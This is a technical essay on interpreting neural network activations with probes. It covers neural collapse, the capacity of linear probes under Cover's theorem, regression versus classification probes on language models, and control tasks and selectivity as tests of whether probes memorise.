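Activations that appear to have collapsed into one cluster per class can still preserve distinctions within each class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the five merged labels until it converged, and confirmed by the usual measure that the activations had collapsed into five clusters. Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes formed separate smaller clusters, which were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five clusters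 in two, without access to the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. After they matched the groups to the original classes, the classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

A network that separates aeroplanes from dogs, which look very different, does not necessarily preserve small steps along a continuous parameter. Yang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, whose official groups contain related classes. The representations of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did those of crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles and motorcycles. The integers 72 and 73 may be more like crabs and lobsters than like aeroplanes and dogs. On CIFAR-10, the fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, the third architecture that Yang and colleagues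 report.

On the other hand, a residue does not have to be large for a probe to find it. Suppose that h consists of two numbers, 10c and θ/1000. The variance within the categories is then less than a hundred-thousandth of the variance between them, and a plot of the activations would seem to show just two points. A linear regression nevertheless recovers every integer exactly, by multiplying the second number by 1,000. What matters is the size of the residue relative to noise and rounding, not relative to the distance between categories. (A regression with a penalty on large coefficients might miss the residue and fall back on the label, with an R² of 0.75.)

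The measure of collapse that Papyan and colleagues used compares the spread within categories to the spread between them only along the directions in which the category averages differ, so it also ignores variation at right angles to those directions. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports such variation in a model trained on images of living things with species labels. Differences in appearance within a species survived extensive training, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. One reason the paper gives is that the training data had 952,000 classes but the activations had only 768 dimensions, far too few for all the class averages to be equally far apart.

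Other recent work suggests that full collapse is uncommon outside easy tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the data of Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of within-category to between-category variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for the hardest task, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. In its own experiments, the spread within a category averaged about a third of the length of the category's mean activation vector. *The Sign Code* (2026) found a ratio above 1 for most of the network widths and depths it tested, even though the signs of the activations alone were enough to recover the categories. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also argues that standard training may not produce collapse.

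*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025), by contrast, proves that an idealised three-layer network, trained by a continuous form of gradient descent, converges to collapse within categories. This is compatible with the opposing results if real training usually stops before collapse is complete. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that the variance within categories shrinks at a different pace from the training loss, so a network whose loss has levelled off may still have substantial variance within categories.

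Most of this evidence for collapse also comes from the images the networks trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to test images. Researchers usually probe a network on inputs that were not in its training set, so they are more likely to find a residue.

Networks even keep parameters that have no bearing on the category. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify objects in computer-generated images, then fitted linear probes for other properties. On one dataset, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99 for probes of a convolutional network and 0.21 for probes of the raw pixels. For viewing angle, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.04. The network had made both parameters much easier to decode linearly than they were in the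 pixels, although the training labels did not include them.

*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang et al., 2024) offers a partial explanation. Xie and colleagues trained convolutional networks on synthetic images of single objects in random positions and poses, some to name the object's category, out of 117, and others to estimate its distance, position or rotation. The networks' internal representations were very similar until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than networks with the same target but different initial random weights. Xie and colleagues also found evidence that when a parameter varies in the training images, networks tend to represent it, even if it is not their target, instead of becoming insensitive to it.

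Training can also make a parameter harder to decode when the task does not require it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour. The properties that a network did not have to classify were harder to decode from it than from an untrained network, and decoding accuracy for them fell from layer to layer. Together with the results of Xie and colleagues, this suggests that a probe is more likely to recover an unneeded parameter from a middle layer than from a layer near the output.

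The remaining information about the parameter may also be more precise at some values than at others. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, analyse this with Fisher information, F(θ), which measures how sharply a noisy code changes when θ changes slightly. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/F(θ). A code that is efficient for categorising has a high F near the boundary, where a small step can change the likely label, and a lower F elsewhere. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that activations changed faster near category boundaries, and that this effect was stronger in deeper layers. If F were 1 at a boundary at magnitude 50 and 0.01 at magnitude 90, the typical error of an unbiased estimate would be at least 1 at 50 and at least 10 at 90. A single R² for the whole range would not show this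 difference.

### A hard category code without residue

Decoding in both directions breaks down only if h is a hard category code without residue. This means that within a category, the distribution of h is the same for every value of the parameter:

p(h | θ) = p(h | c), or equivalently I(θ; h | c) = 0

The activations may vary within a category, for example with the wording of the sentence, as long as that variation is unrelated to the magnitude. Even the most flexible probe can then do no better than predict the average magnitude of each category. Its R² is 0.75 on the integers from 0 to 99, but 0 on the integers from 50 to 99 alone. The condition fails if the activations encode a confidence that varies with the magnitude inside a category, or if there is any systematic difference between the activations for 72 and 73.

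For decoder-only language models, the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues all but rules out an exact code of this kind in h as a whole, though rounding could still bring a model close to one. A model could also keep a hard label in one part of h and the magnitude in another, with later layers using only the label. A regression on the whole of h would then decode the magnitude very well, even though the network used only the category.

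## What restricting the probe to simple functions changes

An unrestricted probe can decode any category from a lossless code, and it can decode a parameter from very small differences within a category. Many researchers therefore use only simple probes, usually linear ones. A linear probe misses information that h contains only in a scrambled form, so its success shows that the information is present in a simpler form. The restriction helps much less in settling the dispute between the two teams, since a linear probe can often decode both magnitude and "50 or more".

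### Arguments for and against simple probes

One argument for linear probes is that they start the same way as a unit in the next layer, by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If a linear probe can decode "50 or more", a single unit could detect that category in one step. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) quotes an early version of this reasoning from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who pointed out that a deep classifier has to end with a representation that a linear classifier can easily use.

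Another argument for simple probes is that a complex probe may do the computation itself. Suppose a prompt contains "37 × 48", and an early layer represents the two factors but not yet their product. A multi-layer probe with enough training examples can learn to multiply, and so can decode the product from that layer anyway. A linear probe cannot multiply, so if it fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 15, the network has probably done the multiplication in between.

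Critics reply that networks may store a property in a form that no linear probe can read. Pimentel and colleagues cite Saphra and Lopez, who argued in 2019 that most representations are not trained to make information linearly separable, so researchers should not expect it to be. Later layers also apply nonlinear functions, so they may be able to use a code that a linear probe cannot read. In the circular code described earlier, a linear regression reached an R² of only about 0.61, although h specified every integer exactly.

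Whether a linear probe succeeds can also depend on how the experimenter defines the labels. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello could not find linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes worked once another researcher relabelled the squares as "mine", "the opponent's" and empty. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the network had the same information in both cases.

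### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues argued that a probe should be judged on both accuracy and complexity, because using either one alone leads to absurd conclusions. The most accurate probe reveals only what was in the text, by the theorem on lossless codes. Judging on simplicity alone favors a representation that contains almost no analysis of the text.

They used one-hot codes to show the second problem. A one-hot code gives each word its own position in a long vector, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so it identifies the word but contains nothing about its context. They trained linear probes for parts of speech in five languages and measured each probe's complexity by the nuclear norm of its coefficient matrix, a measure of the matrix's overall size. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level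 of complexity. This was partly due to the task, since looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels already gave between 72% and 87% accuracy, depending on the language.

Their alternative is to train many probes of different complexity and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurately probes can decode a representation across the whole range of complexity.

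They also measured complexity by how much a probe could memorise, so that linear and multi-layer probes could be compared on one scale. They shuffled the training labels, retrained each probe, and recorded how many of the shuffled labels it learned. On the simple tasks, probes with little capacity to memorise did as well as those with a lot. They then tried dependency parsing, a harder task in which the probe must recover the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. BERT's hypervolume on English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. On Marathi, however, BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

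Pareto probing is useful for comparing representations, but its results depend on how the experimenter measures complexity, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. One measure is the rank of the probe's coefficient matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses. Suppose a network gives each integer from 0 to 99 its own position in a one-hot code. A linear probe can decode "50 or more" by giving a coefficient of +1 to the positions for 50 to 99 and −1 to the rest. This probe is a lookup table with 100 entries, but it has rank one, the lowest possible, just like a probe that applies one threshold to a code in which the integers lie along a straight line. A probe that decodes "prime" from the one-hot code also has rank one. The nuclear norm, another measure, depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times larger, the same probe needs coefficients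 only a tenth as large, so it appears simpler.

### A straight code suits both teams

Suppose layer 12 represents magnitude along a straight line, with some noise:

h = θu + noise

Here u is a fixed direction. If the noise follows the same normal distribution for every integer, one weighted sum of the numbers in h contains all the information h has about θ. Given enough data, a linear regression finds this sum and rescales it to estimate the magnitude. A linear classifier for "50 or more" finds the same sum and compares it with a threshold. The two teams would have trained essentially the same probe, so no measure of complexity could be a reason to prefer one team's description of the network over the other's.

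The same is true of a classifier with more categories. The scores derived earlier for ordered intervals were x, 2x, 3x and so on, each minus a constant, so their coefficients all lie along one direction. Even a classifier with 100 categories, one for each integer, needs only rank one on a straight code. One direction could also be enough on a one-hot code, if the classifier used the positions as a lookup table. But ordinary training would normally give each integer its own direction, because the code places 72 no closer to 73 than to 5. The coefficients of a many-way classifier can therefore reveal the shape of a code even when the classifier's accuracy does not.

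If h contained only the category label, a linear classifier would also be perfect and a linear regression would reach an R² of 0.75, the same results an unrestricted probe would get. Restricting the probe to linear functions changes nothing in either of the two cases the teams disagree about.

### How much a linear probe can memorise

A linear probe sounds like a weak one, but this depends on the number of dimensions. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat surface can divide N points in d dimensions into two labelled groups. If the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points of a plane lying on one line, the number is

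C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

The formula comes from adding the points one at a time. If some surface that separates the existing points as required also passes through the new point, a slight tilt can put the new point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one label is possible. The number of labellings of the existing points that allow both labels is C(N, d−1), the count for one dimension fewer, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

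For 100 integers on a line, d is 1 and the formula gives 200 labellings. These are the labellings that switch once along the line, such as "43 or more" and "less than 43", plus the two that give every integer the same label. When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. A linear probe can therefore split 100 points in general position in a 3,584-dimensional layer in all 2^100 ways, about 10^30. The probe has 3,584 coefficients and a constant, and fitting 100 labels imposes only 100 conditions on them.

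Suppose an experimenter averages h over many sentences to get one vector per integer, then trains a linear classifier on the 100 vectors. Unless the vectors lie exactly in a space of few dimensions, the classifier can fit "50 or more", "prime" and labels assigned by coin flip equally well. A linear regression can likewise fit any 100 target values.

As with the shuffled code, testing on new sentences about the same integers may not expose this memorisation, but leaving some integers out of the training set entirely does. On the missing integers, a probe trained on coin-flip labels falls to 50% accuracy, while a probe for "50 or more" on a straight code still succeeds. Leaving out a run such as 60 to 79 is stricter than leaving out scattered integers, since a probe might label 73 correctly just because its code resembles those of 72 and 74. This test distinguishes ordered codes from memorised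 tables, but a hard category code also passes.

More training data reduces the risk only gradually. With N = 2(d + 1) training points in d dimensions, a linear classifier can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings. For 3,584 dimensions, that is 7,170 points. The classifier can fit nearly all labellings of 6,000 points and almost none of 8,500.

Bassi and Tomar (2026) report a large gap between training and test scores in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They trained linear probes for ordered quantities on 4,000 activations and tested them on 1,000, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For the depth of nested brackets, from 0 to 10, the probes scored at least 99% in training but only 53% to 57% on the test set, where chance was about 9%. They attribute the gap to accidental correlations between particular bracket characters and depths. It may also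 have a more general cause. Each h in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, so by Cover's count a linear classifier could fit nearly any two-way labelling of 4,000 activations in general position.

Their regressions for the size of numbers had a similar problem. The target was the exponent of the largest power of ten at or below each number, from 0 to 8. Training R² was above 0.93 in all three models, but the best test R² was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, test R² fell below zero. Probes for indentation level in Python code and for the column of a table did better, all scoring above 94% on the test set at their best layers.

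To see how the models arrange these quantities, Bassi and Tomar also averaged the activations for each value and found the principal components, the directions along which the averages vary most. For bracket depth, one component accounted for more than 90% of the variance in middle and late layers, and they conclude that the averages lie on a one-dimensional curve. But in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 all pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 pointed in a different one. A network that represented only the category "inside brackets" would produce much the same pattern. There was some evidence of finer distinctions in depth, including a component of the activations that increased steadily with depth.

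For the size of numbers, the averages needed four or five components and showed no clear order, even though a linear regression could partly decode the target.

### Exclusive-or combinations

By Cover's formula, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in a plane. If the points are the corners of a square, with coordinates a and b that are each 0 or 1, the two missing labellings are exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and its opposite. A linear probe given only a and b can get at most three of the four corners right for exclusive-or, for example by computing "a or b".

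Some categories based on a parameter are the exclusive-or of two thresholds. A whole number is between 40 and 60 when exactly one of "40 or more" and "61 or more" is true, and a linear probe cannot decode this band from a straight code. If a network added a direction for the exclusive-or of the two thresholds, a linear probe could decode the band too. With directions for any two binary features a and b and for their exclusive-or x, a linear probe can decode all 16 labellings of the four combinations of a and b. For example, "a and b" is (a + b − x)/2.

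Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often contain such directions. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the full stop that ended each statement. On statements left out of training, the probes could decode almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true, even though the model has no obvious use for this combination.

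A linear probe on the model's 5,120 dimensions could fit any labelling of the roughly 2,400 training statements, so the evidence is its accuracy on held-out statements. As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Linear probes could still decode "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better than 75% on the combination, so the extra direction seems to come from training.

People who replied to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* offered several explanations. One was interference. If a model computes slightly differently when b is present, that difference may let a probe decode the exclusive-or, even though nothing later in the model uses it. Another was that early layers compute many combinations in advance because it isn't yet settled which ones later layers will use. A third reply proposed that activations vary more along basic properties than along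 derived ones. Marks's plots fit this proposal, since the two basic properties stood out along the first and third principal components, while the combination only became visible from about the sixth.

The result may not hold for every model. One person tried a similar experiment on product reviews with a different model and got over 90% on the separate properties but at most 75% on the combination, though they reported this with low confidence. Another found that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, the score rose above 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training.

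These were informal experiments on a few datasets, and none used thresholds on a number. Still, they weaken the argument that the network must have computed a linearly decodable category for a purpose. In some models, a linear probe might decode "between 40 and 60" even if later layers used only the magnitude.

### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a case in which a model needs both a parameter and a category. To predict where each line will end in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and examined the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

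After layer 1, a linear regression decoded the character count with an R² of 0.985. A linear classifier with 150 categories, one for each count from 1 to 150, had a typical error of about 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5.3 characters. Low counts are more common in wrapped text, so the regression's real error was probably a little smaller. The scores alone are therefore no reason to prefer a description that uses one quantity over one that uses 150 categories.

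The classifier has a separate vector of coefficients for each category, and six principal components accounted for 82% of the variance among the 150 vectors. If the counts were encoded along a straight line, one component would be enough. If each count had an unrelated direction, six components would account for only about 4%. The counts are therefore encoded in order, but not along a straight line. The average activations for the 150 counts support this, since six components captured 95% of their variance and the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve.

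A linear regression can do well on such a curve if one direction rises fairly steadily along it. Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from the high R² that the model stores the count on a line. They suggest two reasons for the curve. On a line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite noise, so a count of 150 would need a much longer vector than a count of 1. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. It also lets the model compare the count with the line width by rotating the curve for one to match the curve for the other, which is impossible in a single dimension.

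A different method makes the same code look like a set of categories. Gurnee and colleagues used a form of dictionary learning, which breaks activations into many components called features, most inactive on any given input. Ten features responded to the character count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Someone who found only one of these features might conclude that the model has a category for "near the middle of the line". But the features overlap and change gradually, and combining the two or three active ones closely recovers the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

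In this task, the category is whether the line has to end, which depends on whether the next word is longer than the space remaining. Late in the model, the average activations for these two lengths lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. This arrangement lets a linear probe separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. When a probe fitted to the averages was tested on real activations, it scored a line-ending case higher than a non-ending case 91% of the time.

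Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model uses the count by changing its activations rather than by probing them. In a prompt where the line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum", they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the count with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Changing only the six main directions was enough. They also report that their first attempts at probing made little progress because they had trained probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

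### Regression and classification on the same model

A classifier's coefficients were also informative in *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), which gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so it must have inferred the mean in some form. The paper trained a linear classifier to distinguish nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Its accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15.

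Nine unrelated categories could produce the same accuracy, so Sarfati and colleagues compared the classifier's nine coefficient vectors and found that they changed smoothly with the mean. They could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training on 350. They note that categories such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not normally show this pattern, because nothing lies halfway between a dog and a horse. The smoothness is good evidence that the model arranges its activations by the mean, but it does not rule out a separate category, such as "500 or more", elsewhere in h.

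They also trained a probe to distinguish 300 from 350 and applied it to other neighbouring pairs. Its accuracy fell as the pairs got further from the original, which they interpret as evidence that the code is curved. This inference is sound only if the probe's threshold moves with the pair. With a threshold fixed at 325, the probe would label both 650 and 700 as the higher value and score 50% even if the code were perfectly straight.

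Changing the activations showed the curvature more directly. Moving them in a straight line from the average activation for 300 towards the average for 700 gave predictions that were centred on 500 at one point on the line, but far too spread out. Moving them along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) compared the scores of regressions and classifiers in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They studied language proficiency, which teachers describe both as a continuous scale and as a set of levels from A1 to C2. They used 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, and merged the top two levels. They probed seven models with linear regression, ordinal regression, a linear classifier, and multi-layer versions of regression and classification. This method is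 loosely related to Pareto probing, since it compares families of probes but doesn't place them on a common scale of complexity.

Their main score is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises large mistakes more than small ones. The table gives the best score over all layers for linear regression and the linear classifier on four of the models. "New collection" means the probe was tested on a collection left out of its training data.

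| Model | Numbers in h | Regression | Classifier | Regression, new collection | Classifier, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Large, 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.640 | 0.581 | 0.520 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.451 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 2,560 | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.404 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 4,096 | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.447 |

Linear regression did better than the classifier on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones. Overfitting may explain the change, since a plain regression with 4,096 coefficients can easily overfit a training set of about 4,800 texts. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models represent proficiency as separate levels. Ordinal regression also looks for a single direction but learns where the boundaries between levels fall. On the 8B model it scored 0.692, and its average over all layers was 0.647, compared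 with 0.531 for linear regression. A single direction therefore worked better than the linear regression results suggested.

Which probe does better also depends on the score. On the smaller Qwen3 model, the regression probe had the higher kappa, but the classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.549 against 0.474. F1 counts only exact matches, so it favours a probe trained to predict the exact level over one trained to come close.

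All of the probes did much worse on new collections. Average kappa across models, layers and kinds of probe fell from 0.587 to 0.379. A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length scored 0.336 on new collections, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had largely learned features of each collection, such as its language, its topics and the way its texts were rated. If so, the comparison between regression and classification partly measured which kind of probe uses those features better, and it cannot show whether the models represent proficiency as a scale or as a set of levels.

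## Control tasks and selectivity

By Cover's count, a linear probe on a wide layer can fit thousands of labels unrelated to anything the network computes. A control task measures how well a probe can do this. The experimenter keeps the activations and the type of probe, replaces the real labels with random ones, and trains the probe again. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

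*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks and selectivity to test whether a probe's success reflects the representation or only what the probe has learned. Selectivity exposes probes that memorise. It is much less useful for deciding between magnitude and the category "50 or more", because both are real regularities that probes can predict more accurately than random labels.

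### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, an annotated collection of English text. They built the control task in four steps.

1. List every distinct word in the collection. Linguists call these word types.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, using the frequencies that the tags have in real text.
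3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on other sentences.

In their illustration, "cat" gets tag 37, "dog" gets tag 15, and "the" and "ran" both get tag 10. Grammar and meaning don't help a probe to predict these tags. It has to recognise the word from h and have memorised the tag that goes with it, so it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. If s is the share of test occurrences whose word appeared in training, the highest accuracy a probe can expect is

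ceiling = s + (1 − s) × (accuracy of guessing)

For example, if 95% of the occurrences are of familiar words and guessing is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 95.5%.

Their second example is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type to always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

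They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives some of the part-of-speech results. Dropout randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs or hidden units at each training step.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 0.4 dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
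| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger probe is more than 20 points more accurate on random tags. Its 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising a tag for each word. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

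For dependencies, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scores each pair of words with one matrix of coefficients. Its accuracy was 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, and one with two hidden layers got 93.9% and 92.0%, a selectivity of 1.9. The multi-layer probes were more accurate on the real task, so Hewitt and Liang allow that a researcher might prefer them when a bilinear probe cannot access some of the information.

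Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on less data also worked for tagging, probably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of words, but for dependencies it considerably lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large coefficients, worked for both tasks at the right strength.

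Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably make multi-layer probes more selective, though it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference for tagging but helped the multi-layer probes for dependencies.

### What the control score measures

Accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, as Hewitt and Liang found when they compared ELMo's two layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and uses them to predict the tags. Probing an untrained network that ran on ELMo's word vectors gave an accuracy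 of 96.3%, close to the second layer's, but a selectivity of only 20.6, so the similar accuracies probably had different causes.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity. They trained probes on random tags using GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. If it did, accuracy should have been about the same for both models. With the reset weights, it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multi-layer probe.

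Li and colleagues also tried a method in which GPT-2 itself produces the tag, after they train a short prefix that is added to its input. This prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8, against 24.4 for the multi-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random-weight model it learned almost nothing about the real tags. It scored 13.1%, where always guessing the most common tag scores 12.6% and the multi-layer probe scored 47.9%. The prompting method therefore ranked last by selectivity but first by the random-weight test. The random-weight comparison is not entirely fair, because resetting the weights also damages GPT-2's ability to produce an answer, which the prompting method relies on. This problem does not affect the drops for the two ordinary probes, which are enough to show that a control score partly measures how easily a probe can identify words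 from the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for a different reason. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their multi-layer probes tended to give plural tags to singular names ending in "s", such as "Operations" in a company's name. They suspected that these probes were combining separate cues in a way that linear probes could not, which would make the multi-layer probes less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so researchers should use the best probe available.

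This reply is somewhat persuasive for parts of speech, where part of the real task is to know the word. But neither team would learn anything about how the network represents size from a probe that memorised a label for each of 100 integers.

Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping the real labels and simplifying the activations instead. Their control function replaces the activation h with something less informative, such as one fixed vector per word, and the gain is the information about the label that this replacement loses. For English parts of speech, BERT's gain was 0.41 bits over one-hot codes and 0.16 bits over fastText vectors, out of 3.61 bits in total.

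Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that control tasks and control functions amount to the same thing. They measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. For real labels T and control labels C, the cross-entropy on the control task minus the cross-entropy on the real task equals

[I(T; h) − I(C; h)] + [H(C) − H(T)] + [KL(C) − KL(T)]

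KL(T) is the number of extra bits a probe needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones, and KL(C) is the same quantity for the control task. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of h, which makes I(C; h) a constant. The difference then equals the information about T, apart from a constant and an error that depends on how well each probe fits. The gain of Pimentel and colleagues has an error of the same form.

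The assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's labels. Each random tag is a fixed function of the word, so activations that identify the word also determine the tag. With the integers, suppose that h is lossless and that exactly half of them, chosen at random, have the control label "yes". Then I(T; h), I(C; h), H(T) and H(C) are all 1 bit, so the first two brackets are zero. This leaves KL(C) − KL(T), the difference in how hard the two sets of labels are to learn. For a lossless code, selectivity therefore measures only ease of learning, not information. The derivation works if the experimenter draws a new random label for every sentence.

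Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity and gain on more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, and found rank correlations between them of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They report that the two criteria "highly agree with each other" because these correlations are about as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are weak, which suggests that selectivity and gain would often favour different probes, and that measuring selectivity in accuracy or in cross-entropy can change which probe looks best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the same part-of-speech control but measures it with codelengths.

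### Random labels for the integers

To build a control for "50 or more", an experimenter can label each integer from 0 to 99 by coin flip, so every sentence about 37 has the same random label. The test can then use new sentences about the same integers.

If h contains magnitude along one direction and nothing else, a linear probe can only set one threshold. On the control task, where the 100 labels are coin flips, the best threshold gets about 59 right on average. The best threshold for "50 or more" gets all 100 right, so selectivity is about 41 points. If h contains only the category, the best the probe can do on the control task is give each half of the integers its more common random label. This is right about 56% of the time, so selectivity is about 44 points. The probe looks highly selective in both cases, and the small difference would be hard to interpret in a real experiment.

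Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their reporting standards for probing, and they take high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is fair if "encodes" means that a probe can decode the property, but in that sense a representation that encodes magnitude along a straight line also encodes "50 or more".

Real activations contain more than one number, and a very small addition can remove the selectivity altogether. Suppose that each integer also has a faint component of its own:

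h = θu + 0.01 v(θ)

Here u is the direction for magnitude, and the 100 vectors v(0) to v(99) have length 1 and are perpendicular to u and to one another. h still represents magnitude perfectly, but a linear probe can now learn any random labelling by giving v(37) a coefficient of +100 if the label for 37 is "yes" and −100 if it is "no", and likewise for every other integer. The probe gets 100% on both the control task and the real task, so its selectivity is zero.

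This example also shows why weight decay can raise selectivity. The probe for "50 or more" can use the score 2θ − 99, which needs a single coefficient of 2 and is at least 1 away from zero for every integer. The memorising probe needs 100 coefficients of size 100 to separate the random labels by the same amount. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is 4 for the first probe and 1,000,000 for the second. A moderate penalty therefore leaves accuracy on the real task unchanged but makes the control task nearly impossible to learn. By changing the penalty, an experimenter could set selectivity anywhere from zero to about 41 points with the same activations.

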